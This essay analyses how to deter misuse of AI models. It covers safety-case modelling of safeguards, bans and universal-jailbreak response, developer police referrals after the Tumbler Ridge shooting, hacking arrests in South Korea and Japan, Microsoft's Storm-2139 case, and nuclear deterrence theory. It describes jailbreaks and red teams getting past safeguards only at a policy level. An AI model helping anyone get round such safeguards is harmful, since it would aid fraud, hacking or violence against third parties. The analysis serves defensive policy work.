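A separate test determines how much time to add for a ban. A second red team tries to regain access despite the know-your-customer checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. This adjustment may well be the weakest part of the measurement, because misusers often use stolen accounts and the figure could therefore depend more on the experts' judgement than on the red team's result.

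The model then converts lost time into fewer successes:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the misuser has had answered, Q is the number they would make per day if the model had no safeguards, and E(r) is the total time spent getting past the safeguards for those requests, including time lost to bans. The chance of causing the harm after a given time is p_pre without safeguards and p_post with them. In words, the same answers give the misuser the same chance of success in both cases, but getting them takes E(r) longer with safeguards.

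Suppose that an attack takes 200 requests, and that the attacker makes 10 a day. Without safeguards this takes 20 days. Getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, and four bans at five days each add another 20, so the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same point. The next table shows what this does to the number of attackers who get that far, if half of them would spend 20 days on the attempt, 35% would spend 40 and a quarter would spend 60. (All the numbers are invented.)

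| Case | Days needed | Attackers who would spend that long |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 50% |
| Safeguards, no bans | 40 | 35% |
| Safeguards and four bans of 5 days | 60 | 25% |
| Safeguards and four bans of half a day | 42 | about 34% |

Together, the safeguards and bans halve the number of attackers who get all 200 answers. But the bans contribute almost nothing if an attacker can get a new account in only half a day. In the same framework, capping the attacker at five requests a day would lengthen the original 20 days to 40, provided that the cap applied to the person and not to each account.

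To get the overall risk, Clymer and colleagues average the chance of success over the different lengths of time that people persist, then multiply it by the expected number of attempts and the damage from each success. They subtract the risk that would exist if nobody had the model, since some attackers would succeed anyway. (Their equation for that baseline contains the success curve for the unprotected model. This seems to be a slip, because they define a separate curve for attackers with no model at all.)

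Most of the model's inputs are expert estimates. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

### Patience and fear

Besides banning users, the hypothetical developer reports them to the authorities if their recorded attempts are serious enough, after a review by a member of staff. But risk is calculated on the assumption that safeguards affect it only through the time an attempt takes, so reporting a user doesn't change the estimate, even if it leads to an arrest.

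The model thus measures denial and leaves out fear of punishment. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that worked on the paper, likewise says in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, that the combined tests show how much safeguards slow attackers down. In the example, an attacker with 60 days to spare continues through four bans, no more worried by the fourth than by the first. A real attacker might take the first ban as a sign that the police could get involved.

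The model also fixes the number of attempts per year in advance, so it treats an impatient attacker who hears about the safeguards and never starts the same as one who starts and runs out of time. The attacker who starts has not been deterred from trying, though, and may have caused some smaller harm along the way.

The model could account for fear by reducing the number of attempts. If a fifth of would-be attackers stayed away because they expected a police report, the share who got all 200 answers would fall from 25% to 20% of the original group, assuming that those who stayed away were as patient as the rest. Leaving fear out probably makes the estimate of risk too high, which is the safer error for a safety case. But it also means that a developer cannot use the safety case to learn whether reporting users deters anyone.

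### Repairing the weakness

A banned misuser can return and use the same trick unless the developer has also fixed the weakness it exploited. If the developer fixes the weakness but doesn't ban the misuser, they can look for another trick from the same account. The fix can hinder misusers more in total, because it also affects people the developer never detected.

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when a novice could afford them. But a serious failure may take longer to fix, so the researchers simulate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

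In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, someone releases a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request. People partway through an attempt then progress as fast as they would with an unprotected model. Risk rises gradually because each attempt still takes time. In the published example, it passes the acceptable threshold after three months. The developer allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it acts in time.

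Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the values they chose for the example. They also assume that the jailbreak does not change how many people try to misuse the model. If news of the jailbreak attracted more attackers, risk would pass the threshold sooner.

An episode in June 2026 suggests that a developer can fix a weakness in its safeguards within three weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. It trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July, 19 days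 after the order.

That is within the one month of the safety case, but the comparison is too favorable to the developer. Nobody could misuse Fable 5 while Anthropic was repairing it, whereas a developer that keeps its model running leaves the weakness open until the repair is ready. The government's order also put Anthropic under unusual pressure. The repair may have hindered attackers very little, because Anthropic says several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also caused more false alarms for legitimate users during ordinary programming.

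Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present. The company aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to find and to shut down successful attacks quickly.

Anthropic has also drafted a proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for deciding which jailbreaks need the fastest response. The scheme scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

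A fast response matters most for the harms that this kind of safety case handles worst. Clymer and colleagues warn that their argument is difficult to make if a few requests can cause significant harm, and that a developer probably could not update its safeguards in time if the harm followed quickly. They leave such cases to future work. Google described a credential theft that took six hours, so even daily repairs would have come too late. A ban the next morning would have taken away only an account the attacker had already finished using.

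## Police reports, arrests and lawsuits

Any penalty heavier than a ban has to come from someone outside the company, such as a police force, a court or a government that imposes sanctions. They may learn of the misuse from the developer or from a victim.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

A *police referral* is a report about a user that a developer makes to law enforcement on its own initiative. OpenAI says that automated systems flag ChatGPT conversations for a trained reviewer, who reads them in context. If a conversation suggests serious real-world harm, the company investigates further and rates the risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

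OpenAI sets this threshold and decides who meets it. Brian Fishman, its head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry in November 2026 that experts in OpenAI's legal team make these judgements, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

The threshold is about violence, so it leaves out most fraud and hacking. OpenAI usually responds to those by banning the accounts and, where appropriate, sharing its findings with partners. Nimmo, who writes the company's threat reports, counted more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted since February 2024. The partners may include the police, but fraudsters have little reason to expect OpenAI to report them.

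Sexual images of children are an exception, because American law requires companies to report them to a clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026.

The police can also request user data from the developer. Under OpenAI's policy on such requests (OpenAI, 2026), American authorities need a subpoena, court order or warrant for information about an account, and a warrant for the conversations. A judge grants a warrant only on *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The request must also identify the account unambiguously, so police who know only that a burglar used ChatGPT cannot ask for the conversations of everyone who asked about locks.

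Police outside the United States sometimes have to request OpenAI's records through a legal assistance treaty between governments, which can be slow. American police can ask OpenAI to preserve records for 90 days and then for another 90, but this covers only records the company still has. OpenAI tells users about a request before handing over their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. This notice protects innocent users but also warns guilty ones that the police are interested in them.

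OpenAI received 620 requests for account information, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Some presumably concerned suspects who had confided in ChatGPT about a crime but had not used it to commit the crime, so these figures do not measure how often the police pursue misuse.

Once investigators have a suspect, prosecutors can usually rely on laws that predate frontier AI models. Breaking into a company's network is a crime whether a person or a model wrote the code. A harmed company can also sue without waiting for a prosecutor, and ask the court to order others to hand over records that identify the culprit.

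Sanctions suit foreign groups such as GTG-1002, whose members are unlikely to stand trial outside their own country. A 2015 American executive order lets the Treasury freeze the assets of people it holds responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad. The Treasury can do this without a conviction, but it has little effect on people with no assets that the United States can reach.

The table summarises these routes, using American legal standards and OpenAI's own rules.

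| Step | Who decides | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Police referral | The developer | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Emergency disclosure | The developer, at the police's request | Belief that the data are necessary to prevent death or serious injury |
| Subpoena for account details | Usually a grand jury, prosecutor or agency | Relevance to an investigation |
| Warrant for conversations | A judge | Probable cause |
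| Civil judgment | A judge or jury | More likely than not |
| Criminal conviction | A judge or jury, once a prosecutor brings charges | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Sanctions | The Treasury | An official finding of responsibility |

A case can fail at any of these steps even if the developer was right about the user. The first step is the least open to outside scrutiny, because a judge never sees a case that the developer decides not to refer.

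### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been discussing gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the authorities, although some employees had urged it to, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

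O'Leary later told the Canadian government that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The conversations may have come closer to the threshold than this suggests. Mother Jones reported that the user had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall, and Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* repeats this. If so, she had named a target, and the reviewers presumably lacked a sign that she was about to act.

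She also used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. Drawing on her chat history and people who knew of it, Mother Jones describes repeated conversations about firearms and mass shootings up to February 2026.

On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five children aged 12 and 13 and a member of staff before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI found the second account and gave it to the police. The public learned of the earlier ban from the Wall Street Journal 11 days after the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

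In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary said that under its revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. Reviewers no longer expect a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police.

According to the letter, OpenAI was working on the new criteria "several months" earlier, which would put that work before the shooting. The company had apparently not reassessed the June account under the new standard. This would have taken less work than reviewing every conversation, since OpenAI already had a list of people it had banned for violent content. The office of Canada's AI minister said in a statement that OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, and that it would be premature to call the company's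 changes sufficient.

A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police would have had to find her, take the report seriously and have legal grounds to act. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, a commentary on the province's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bruno (2026) warns against assuming that one report would certainly have been enough. But the ban alone left the person who had alarmed the reviewers to decide what to do next.

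The case also fits deterrence poorly, because nobody can punish an attacker who dies in the attack. The main value of a referral would have been the chance to intervene, though a visit from the police might also have deterred her by persuading her that they would be watching. The ban didn't stop her from using ChatGPT, and it gave her no sign that anyone outside the company knew.

### Two hundred referrals

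On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also announced new limits on what ChatGPT tells people about weapons and past attacks. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times.

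The figure shows that OpenAI now makes referrals regularly, at more than two a day, but it is little help in estimating the risk to a misuser. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say where it made the referrals or what came of them. The company also published no earlier total for comparison, and outsiders cannot verify the one it gave. Without an earlier figure, nobody can tell whether the revised protocol increased referrals or by how much.

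It would be more useful to know how many accounts were investigated in depth but not referred, which would show how strict the threshold is in practice, and how many referrals the police acted on. If the police followed up 150 of the 200 referrals, a user who met the threshold would have good reason to worry, but if they followed up only ten, referral would deter little more than a ban would.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples of referrals that made a difference. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI may find it hard to include outcomes, because the police do not necessarily tell it what they did.

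### The case against reporting more

Lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police is the obvious remedy after Tumbler Ridge, but it risks more mistaken referrals. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, sets the responsibility to report threats against the duty to protect users' confidentiality. People write about violence because they are novelists, frightened of somebody, or briefly angry, and a reviewer who has only the text may not be able to tell them from someone with a plan. A mistaken referral can also do more harm than a mistaken ban because it may bring armed officers to the door.

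A policy of reporting users to the police can also change their behaviour without making anyone safer. Someone who has violent thoughts and wants help may keep quiet if they expect the developer to call the police, and others may switch to an open-weight model.

Bruno thinks that a rule to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. YouTube made a similar argument to the Southport Inquiry, which is examining how British institutions and technology companies deal with people fixated on violence. Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, said it would be impractical to report every instance of hate speech that the platform removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. YouTube has an interest in saying so, and hate speech is far more common than apparent plans for an attack. Still, a very low threshold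 could produce more reports than the police can handle.

In an invented example, 40 of a developer's users would commit an attack, and the police have 4,000 hours a quarter to spend on the developer's reports. The less time they spend on each report, the less likely they are to stop a dangerous person.

| Reports | Dangerous people among them | Police time per report | Chance of stopping each | People stopped |
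|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 20 hours | 80% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 4 hours | 60% | 18 |
| 20,000 | 38 | 12 minutes | 10% | about 4 |

Sending police 1,000 reports instead of 200 stops two more dangerous people but exposes 790 more innocent people to an investigation. With 20,000 reports, OpenAI identifies nearly all the dangerous people, but police stop only about four of them. The best threshold for reporting depends on how quickly the quality of police work falls as reports accumulate, which OpenAI cannot determine from its own records.

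A badly chosen threshold also weakens the threat of punishment. More referrals raise the chance that the police hear of a case but can lower the chance that they respond, which is *r* in the deterrence condition. The developer can limit the drop in *r* by ranking its reports by urgency and including the supporting evidence, so that officers have more to work from than a single alarming sentence.

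None of these objections justifies leaving the choice entirely to the company. Bruno argues that the public cannot tell whether the system works if nobody can examine the company's private threshold. Canada's Bill C-34 would require AI companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have procedures for crises involving violence or self-harm. The bill was not yet law in late September 2026, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

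### Seven suspects in South Korea

The next two cases began with victims. In October 2026, the Seoul police said they had caught a group suspected of attacking about 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf courses. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes the arrests as the country's first over large-scale hacking with AI. The group allegedly stole 8.2 million records between September 2025 and October 2026 and threatened to publish data from 38 of the organisations. It used AI tools against 60 of its targets, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

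The investigation started in June 2026, when one of the victims filed a complaint. Police caught six suspects between July and September. On 15 October they caught the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old who had once worked testing companies' security. He was in custody when they sent his case to prosecutors on 23 October. The other six were still under investigation, and the reports do not say they were in custody. The charges include extortion and violations of South Korea's law on information networks, neither of which requires the use of AI.

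Four months is fast for a case with so many victims. Police credited their own AI system, which helped them search the evidence and the logs of the organisations the group had attacked. The reports don't mention any conversations obtained from an AI developer.

The early arrests evidently did not deter the ringleader. He is said to have begun using generative AI extensively in August, after the police had started catching his associates, and the attacks reportedly went on into October. He may not have known about the arrests. Some recruits had joined through Telegram just to make threatening phone calls, and he may have regarded them as expendable. He may also have thought he was safer than they were.

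The group demanded a combined 360 million won (about $272,000), but the broadcaster SBS reported that only one company paid, and only 300,000 won ($226), according to Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. Almost any penalty would exceed that gain. But offenders act on the gain they expect, and the group kept sending demands even though most went unpaid. The victims' refusal to pay was a form of denial. Hearing about the $226 as well as the arrests may discourage some would-be extortionists who would have risked prison for $272,000.

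### A teenager in Japan

On the evening of 4 November 2025, someone sent false commands to the servers of Bandai Channel, a Japanese anime streaming service, and cancelled 46,812 subscriptions in less than four hours. The service did not fully recover until December. Its operator, Bandai Namco Filmworks, went to the police. The Straits Times' *Japanese teen arrested for cyberattack that unsubscribed over 46,000 anime accounts* reports that they arrested a 15-year-old from near Tokyo on 4 July 2026.

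Police had already arrested him in June on suspicion of entering the service through another member's account. That offence led them to the larger attack, according to Lebanon24's *فتى يستخدم ChatGPT في هجوم إلكتروني.. حذف 46 ألف حساب!*, which draws on a report in The Independent. He is suspected of fraudulent obstruction of business and has admitted the allegations.

ChatGPT's contribution seems to have been modest. NDTV's *15-Year-Old Arrested In Japan For Using ChatGPT To Delete 46,000 Anime Accounts* reports that the boy told investigators he had written the source code himself and turned to ChatGPT because the program was slow. His requests may have looked like ordinary programming to OpenAI.

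The teenager said he had nothing against Bandai Namco and had chosen it because he could log into many accounts there. A senior investigator said the internet can give people a false sense of anonymity that makes it easy to commit crimes. If this was true of the teenager, he underestimated the chance of being identified, and news of his arrest could correct the same mistake in others. The size of the penalty probably matters less here, because Japan sends juvenile suspects to family courts, which put rehabilitation first, and a 15-year-old is unlikely to have known what they would impose.

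### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 before it could name the group's members. The company had discovered in July 2024 that outsiders were using its customers' stolen keys to reach AI models on its Azure cloud service. Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, described the case in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Some members developed tools for abusing the models, others sold access to them, and customers used them to make prohibited images, many of which were sexual images of celebrities.

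In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website that the group relied on. The lawsuit worked partly by denial, because it took away the website before anyone had lost a case. It also helped Microsoft learn more about the group. In February 2025, the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing referrals to the police in several countries.

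The members' reactions are the most direct evidence in these cases of what misusers think about a legal threat. When the court papers became public in January, people in the group's chat channels speculated about who the ten defendants were and what might happen to them. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame others in the group.

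Those emails suggest that at least some members took the lawsuit seriously. They also show that organised misuse is vulnerable because each member's safety depends on the others' silence, and anyone who expects to be caught has reason to talk first. Because Microsoft did not name the ten defendants, other members were also left wondering whether they were being sued. But Microsoft's account does not establish whether the members stopped misusing AI, and those who published the lawyers' details responded with intimidation.

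### Certainty, speed and selection

The next table compares the four cases. The penalties are the latest ones reported, and none of the cases had produced a reported conviction.

| Case | Date of misuse | Who detected it | Delay | Penalty | AI records needed as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 to February 2026 | OpenAI, first account only | No referral in the eight months before the attack | Account ban | Yes for an early warning, no for identifying the attacker afterwards |
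| South Korea | September 2025 to October 2026 | A victim | 13 months from the first attacks to the ringleader's arrest | Custody for the ringleader | None reported |
| Japan | 4 November 2025 | The streaming company | 8 months to arrest for the attack | Arrest | Apparently not |
| Storm-2139 | From 2024 | Microsoft | 5 months from discovery to lawsuit | Loss of a website, public naming | Probably, since the misuse took place on the AI service |

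In both cases that led to arrests, the victims noticed the attack and supplied much of the evidence, and it is not clear that the police needed the developer's help. The chance of punishment for hacking may therefore depend more on whether victims complain and the police have skilled investigators than on how well a developer searches its logs. The developer's searches matter more for planned violence, because there is no victim to complain before the attack and the conversation may be the only warning. The developer's threshold for referring users to the police thus matters most for people planning violence, who are often the hardest to deter.

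The delays would matter to an impatient offender. The fraudster in the earlier example would give an arrest after eight months about a fifth less weight than an immediate one, and an arrest after 13 months about a third less. The sentence would come even later. In South Korea, the delay also gave the group time to attack more organisations. The ban in Tumbler Ridge was the quickest of the four penalties but achieved the least.

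The table leaves out attackers who have not been caught, so it can't be read as a success rate. For example, in the same autumn that South Korea's police announced the arrests, they were also investigating attacks on three of the country's largest banks, in which the hackers appeared to have used AI. At least 25,000 customers of one bank had lost personal data, and there was no indication of who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks*.

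Lists of attacks have the opposite bias, because they probably leave out plans that somebody abandoned after a warning or that the police quietly stopped. Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, for example, reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works with technology companies, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which people allegedly used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths.

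The delays in the table are misleading for the same reason. Suppose police solve 10 of 100 attacks within a year, typically after eight months, and the other 90 remain open. A list of solved cases would show a culprit in every case and a typical delay of eight months, even though an attacker's chance of arrest within the year was 10%.

A fair estimate of the chance of punishment would have to start with the offences. Researchers could take every attack reported to one country's police in a given year, record whether there was evidence of AI use, and check after two years how many had led to an arrest, a charge or a conviction. The result would overstate the true chance, because it would leave out attacks that victims never noticed or reported. For referrals, a developer could similarly follow all the accounts it banned for violent content in one quarter, including those it decided not to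 report.

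## What makes a threat of retaliation believable

A defender that has caught a misuser may still decide not to punish them. Investigations and lawsuits cost money, customers learn from a public case that the safeguards failed, and punishment does not undo the harm. If misusers expect the defender to hold back for these reasons, even a severe penalty will do little to deter them.

### A game in two moves

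Game theorists describe the problem as a game in which the misuser first decides whether to misuse a model, and the defender sees what happened and then decides whether to punish. The payoffs below are invented.

| Outcome | Misuser | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No misuse | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse without punishment | +5 | −10 |
| Misuse with punishment | −5 | −12 |

At the second move, after the misuse has taken place, the defender loses 12 by punishing it and 10 by letting it go, so it doesn't punish. The misuser expects this and goes ahead, even if the defender threatened punishment beforehand. The penalty is large enough to deter, but the misuser doesn't believe the defender would impose it.

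Now suppose the defender first does something that lowers its payoff from leaving misuse unpunished by 3, to −13. Punishing is then the better choice. The misuser expects −5 from misuse, so it refrains, and both sides get 0. Because no misuse occurs, the defender never incurs the extra loss. Any reduction greater than 2 would have the same effect.

A commitment can still go wrong, because some misusers will not have heard of it or will not care. The defender then has to punish them and ends up with −12, which is 2 worse than before. If a share *q* of misusers give up because of the commitment, the defender gains on average when

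10 × q > 2 × (1 − q)

or when *q* is above one sixth. In this example, a commitment that discourages only one misuser in five is worth making.

The game also assumes that the two sides meet only once, whereas a developer keeps facing new misusers. Punishing a misuser lowers the developer's payoff by 2, but deterring a later misuse avoids a loss of 10, so punishment is worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of preventing one later misuse. A developer can build a reputation for punishing misuse, provided that other misusers hear about its cases. Governments planning for nuclear war could hardly count on this, since after such a war there might be no reputation left to protect.

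How believable a threat is also depends on the penalty. Closing an account does a developer little harm and stops the misuse, so the developer would usually want to do it even without having threatened to. Threats to sue are less believable, and threats to act against another state are the least believable, because a state can retaliate.

### Commitment and chance

The American economist Thomas Schelling made commitment central to the theory of deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that people can strengthen their position by giving up some of their own choices, as long as the commitment is visible and hard to undo. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows that the army will have to fight.

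The closest counterpart for an AI developer is a legal duty, such as the American requirement to report sexual images of children. A developer bound by it cannot lawfully decline to report a case because doing so would be embarrassing or expensive. A published policy is less binding because the developer can change it, as OpenAI did with its threshold for police referrals. A developer that breaks a published promise can still lose customers or attract a regulator's attention. Developers may find commitment easier than the superpowers did, since a court can enforce a reporting duty but could never have forced Washington or Moscow to retaliate.

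Schelling also described a *threat that leaves something to chance*, in which a government takes steps that raise the risk of a nuclear war neither side chooses. A government might do this over a minor provocation because nobody would believe a threat to destroy itself by starting the war deliberately. Schelling compared this to rocking a rowing boat to make a companion row. The danger is easier to believe than a threat to capsize the boat deliberately, because the person rocking it may not be fully in control.

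In the game above, the misuser gives up once the chance of punishment exceeds 50%, so the defender does not need to make punishment certain. A police referral creates this kind of uncertainty because the police then decide what to do, and the misuser can no longer rely on the developer's reluctance to punish. This only partly matches Schelling's version, in which both sides are in danger and the danger recedes if either gives way. A referral mostly endangers the misuser, and the developer cannot call it off.

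When a government threatens to retaliate for state-sponsored misuse, the risk that the conflict escalates out of control may make the threat more believable, but that risk can fall on the wrong country. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, imagine Iranian operatives stealing the plans for an American fighter jet through a server in China, using North Korean coding techniques. The United States wrongly blames China and paralyses Chinese military networks for a week. China attacks Washington's electricity grid in response, killing several people, and an American missile then kills two dozen Chinese programmers.

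### Evidence that survives the attack

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that a country's ability to deter depends on the force it would have left after a surprise attack, its *second-strike* capability, and that the number of weapons it has in peacetime is a poor measure of this. The surviving forces also have to receive the order to retaliate, reach the enemy's territory and get past its defences. A failure at any step is enough to undermine the threat, as it is in the chain from detection to punishment.

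*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the value of a second strike into a formula. A state gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before the rival can use it, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the upfront cost. If D is 100 and I is 1 (invented values), a first strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 12. The prize has to exceed 102 if the chance is 50%, and 910 if it is 10%. An arsenal that is hard to destroy therefore deters even a state with much to gain.

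A misuser's nearest equivalent to a successful first strike is an attack that leaves no usable evidence. If the misuser keeps the proceeds only when the evidence is gone, the same formula applies, with D as the loss from punishment. The defender's equivalent of a second-strike force is its logs, their backups, and investigators who can still work after the attack. A developer strengthens this force by keeping copies of the logs where an intruder in the main system cannot alter them.

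The comparison with nuclear deterrence is more useful for evidence than for motives. A nuclear first strike targets the other side's retaliatory force, whereas most people who misuse AI models want somebody else's money or data and never touch the developer's records. Developers delete those records anyway when the retention period ends, often after 30 days, so the evidence needed for retaliation can be lost without an attack. However, other organisations also hold evidence. The Seoul police searched the logs of the organisations that the hackers had attacked, so the loss of an AI company's records would not necessarily have protected the group.

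### Rewarding restraint

A threat deters only if the threatened party can avoid the penalty by behaving. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a demand to stop or be shot implies a promise not to shoot someone who stops. Strategists call this *assurance*. A country that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back, and may attack first.

Punishing people who behave weakens deterrence, as the game's payoffs show. Unpunished misuse is worth 5, and punishment reduces a player's payoff by 10. If punishment follows 60% of misuse, misuse is worth 5 − 6 = −1 on average, which deters it only if behaving is worth more. If the defender also punishes 20% of the people who behave, behaving is worth −2 on average, and misuse becomes the better choice. To deter misuse, the chance of being punished for it must be more than 50 percentage points higher than the chance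 of being punished for behaving.

Innocent users of a hosted model run very little risk of a ban, so for most people the gap between the risk of punishment for misuse and for legitimate use is wide enough. The gap can be much narrower for security professionals, whose requests look like an attacker's, though Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives them some assurance that they won't be punished for legitimate work. Appeals also help, as do warnings that have no further consequences if the user stops. This parallel with nuclear deterrence holds better than most of the others, and developers need to give assurance more than nuclear powers did, because they judge millions of people and make mistakes about some of them.

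### Protecting other people

American nuclear weapons were meant to protect Western Europe as well as the United States, an arrangement known as *extended deterrence*. Schelling thought that a threat to defend one's own country is believable in itself, but that a threat to go to war for another country has to be made believable. The American troops stationed in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet advance, but their deaths would have made it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war.

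Nearly every threat that a developer makes against misusers is extended in this sense, because the victims are usually strangers. This reduces the developer's incentive to commit to punishing misuse. In the game, the defender lost 10 from misuse. Suppose the harm is still 10 but the developer bears only 1 of it, and still loses 2 by punishing. A commitment then has to discourage more than two thirds of misusers before it benefits the developer, compared with one sixth when the developer bears all the harm. Something has to make the victim's loss partly the developer's own, as the troops in Berlin did for the United States. Liability to victims or a customer's right to cancel a contract could do this.

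Governments have a similar problem when the victims live abroad. American authorities have less reason to spend money on a theft of Mexican data than on one of American data, even if both the misuser and the model's developer are within their reach. The parallel holds for incentives, but the danger to a developer is smaller. Washington risked its own cities for its allies, while a developer that defends strangers mostly risks legal fees. The consequences can be worse, however, as when members of Storm-2139 published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

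### Small offences below a large threat

In the 1960s, Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the *stability-instability paradox*. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can feel safer starting a smaller conflict. A threat that deters the most serious attacks can therefore make smaller ones more likely.

State-sponsored hacking fits this pattern fairly well. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They add that no one has taken down the American power grid with such an attack. Spying and data theft have nevertheless continued. In their paper on attribution, Baliga and colleagues leave open whether defenders would do best to reserve deterrence for the largest attacks, even if that meant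 tolerating constant small intrusions.

Much ordinary misuse goes unpunished mostly because police and developers lack the time to pursue it all. The paradox does not explain these cases, because a court can give a small penalty for a small offence, and fear of escalation on either side is not what stops a developer from reporting a fraudster. More investigators would therefore help, even though more missiles would not have helped in Berlin.

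### Which attacks to promise to punish

"Whereas a missile comes with a return address, a computer virus generally does not," said William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defence, in 2010. A Cold War government could commit itself to retaliate with little risk of hitting the wrong country. A defender against cyberattacks has to consider that risk before making such a commitment.

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, punishing the guilty always benefits the defender, so the credibility problem in the first table does not arise. Commitment helps for another reason. After an attack, the defender gives no weight to deterrence, because the attacker has already acted. A defender that sets its policy in advance also counts the attacks that the policy would prevent. For a given attacker and piece of evidence, this adds a term to its calculation:

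(how likely the attacker is to be near the point of indifference) × (chance of the evidence after this attacker's attack − chance of it without any attack) × (net loss from the attack)

The first factor is high if a slightly greater risk would change the attacker's mind, and the second is high if the evidence is informative. The attacker's overall aggressiveness is not a factor. Baliga and colleagues therefore advise prioritizing the most deterrable adversaries, who are easy to identify or sensitive to retaliation, over the most aggressive ones.

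They prove that under the best possible commitment no attacker attacks more often than before, but this does not require more retaliation in every situation. In one of their examples, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time. It gains either 0.25 or 1 from an attack, with equal probability, and retaliation reduces its payoff by 1.

| Evidence | Chance after an attack | Chance without an attack | Retaliation without commitment | Retaliation with commitment |
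|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 0% |
| Strong | 1/2 | 1/6 | 50% | 75% |

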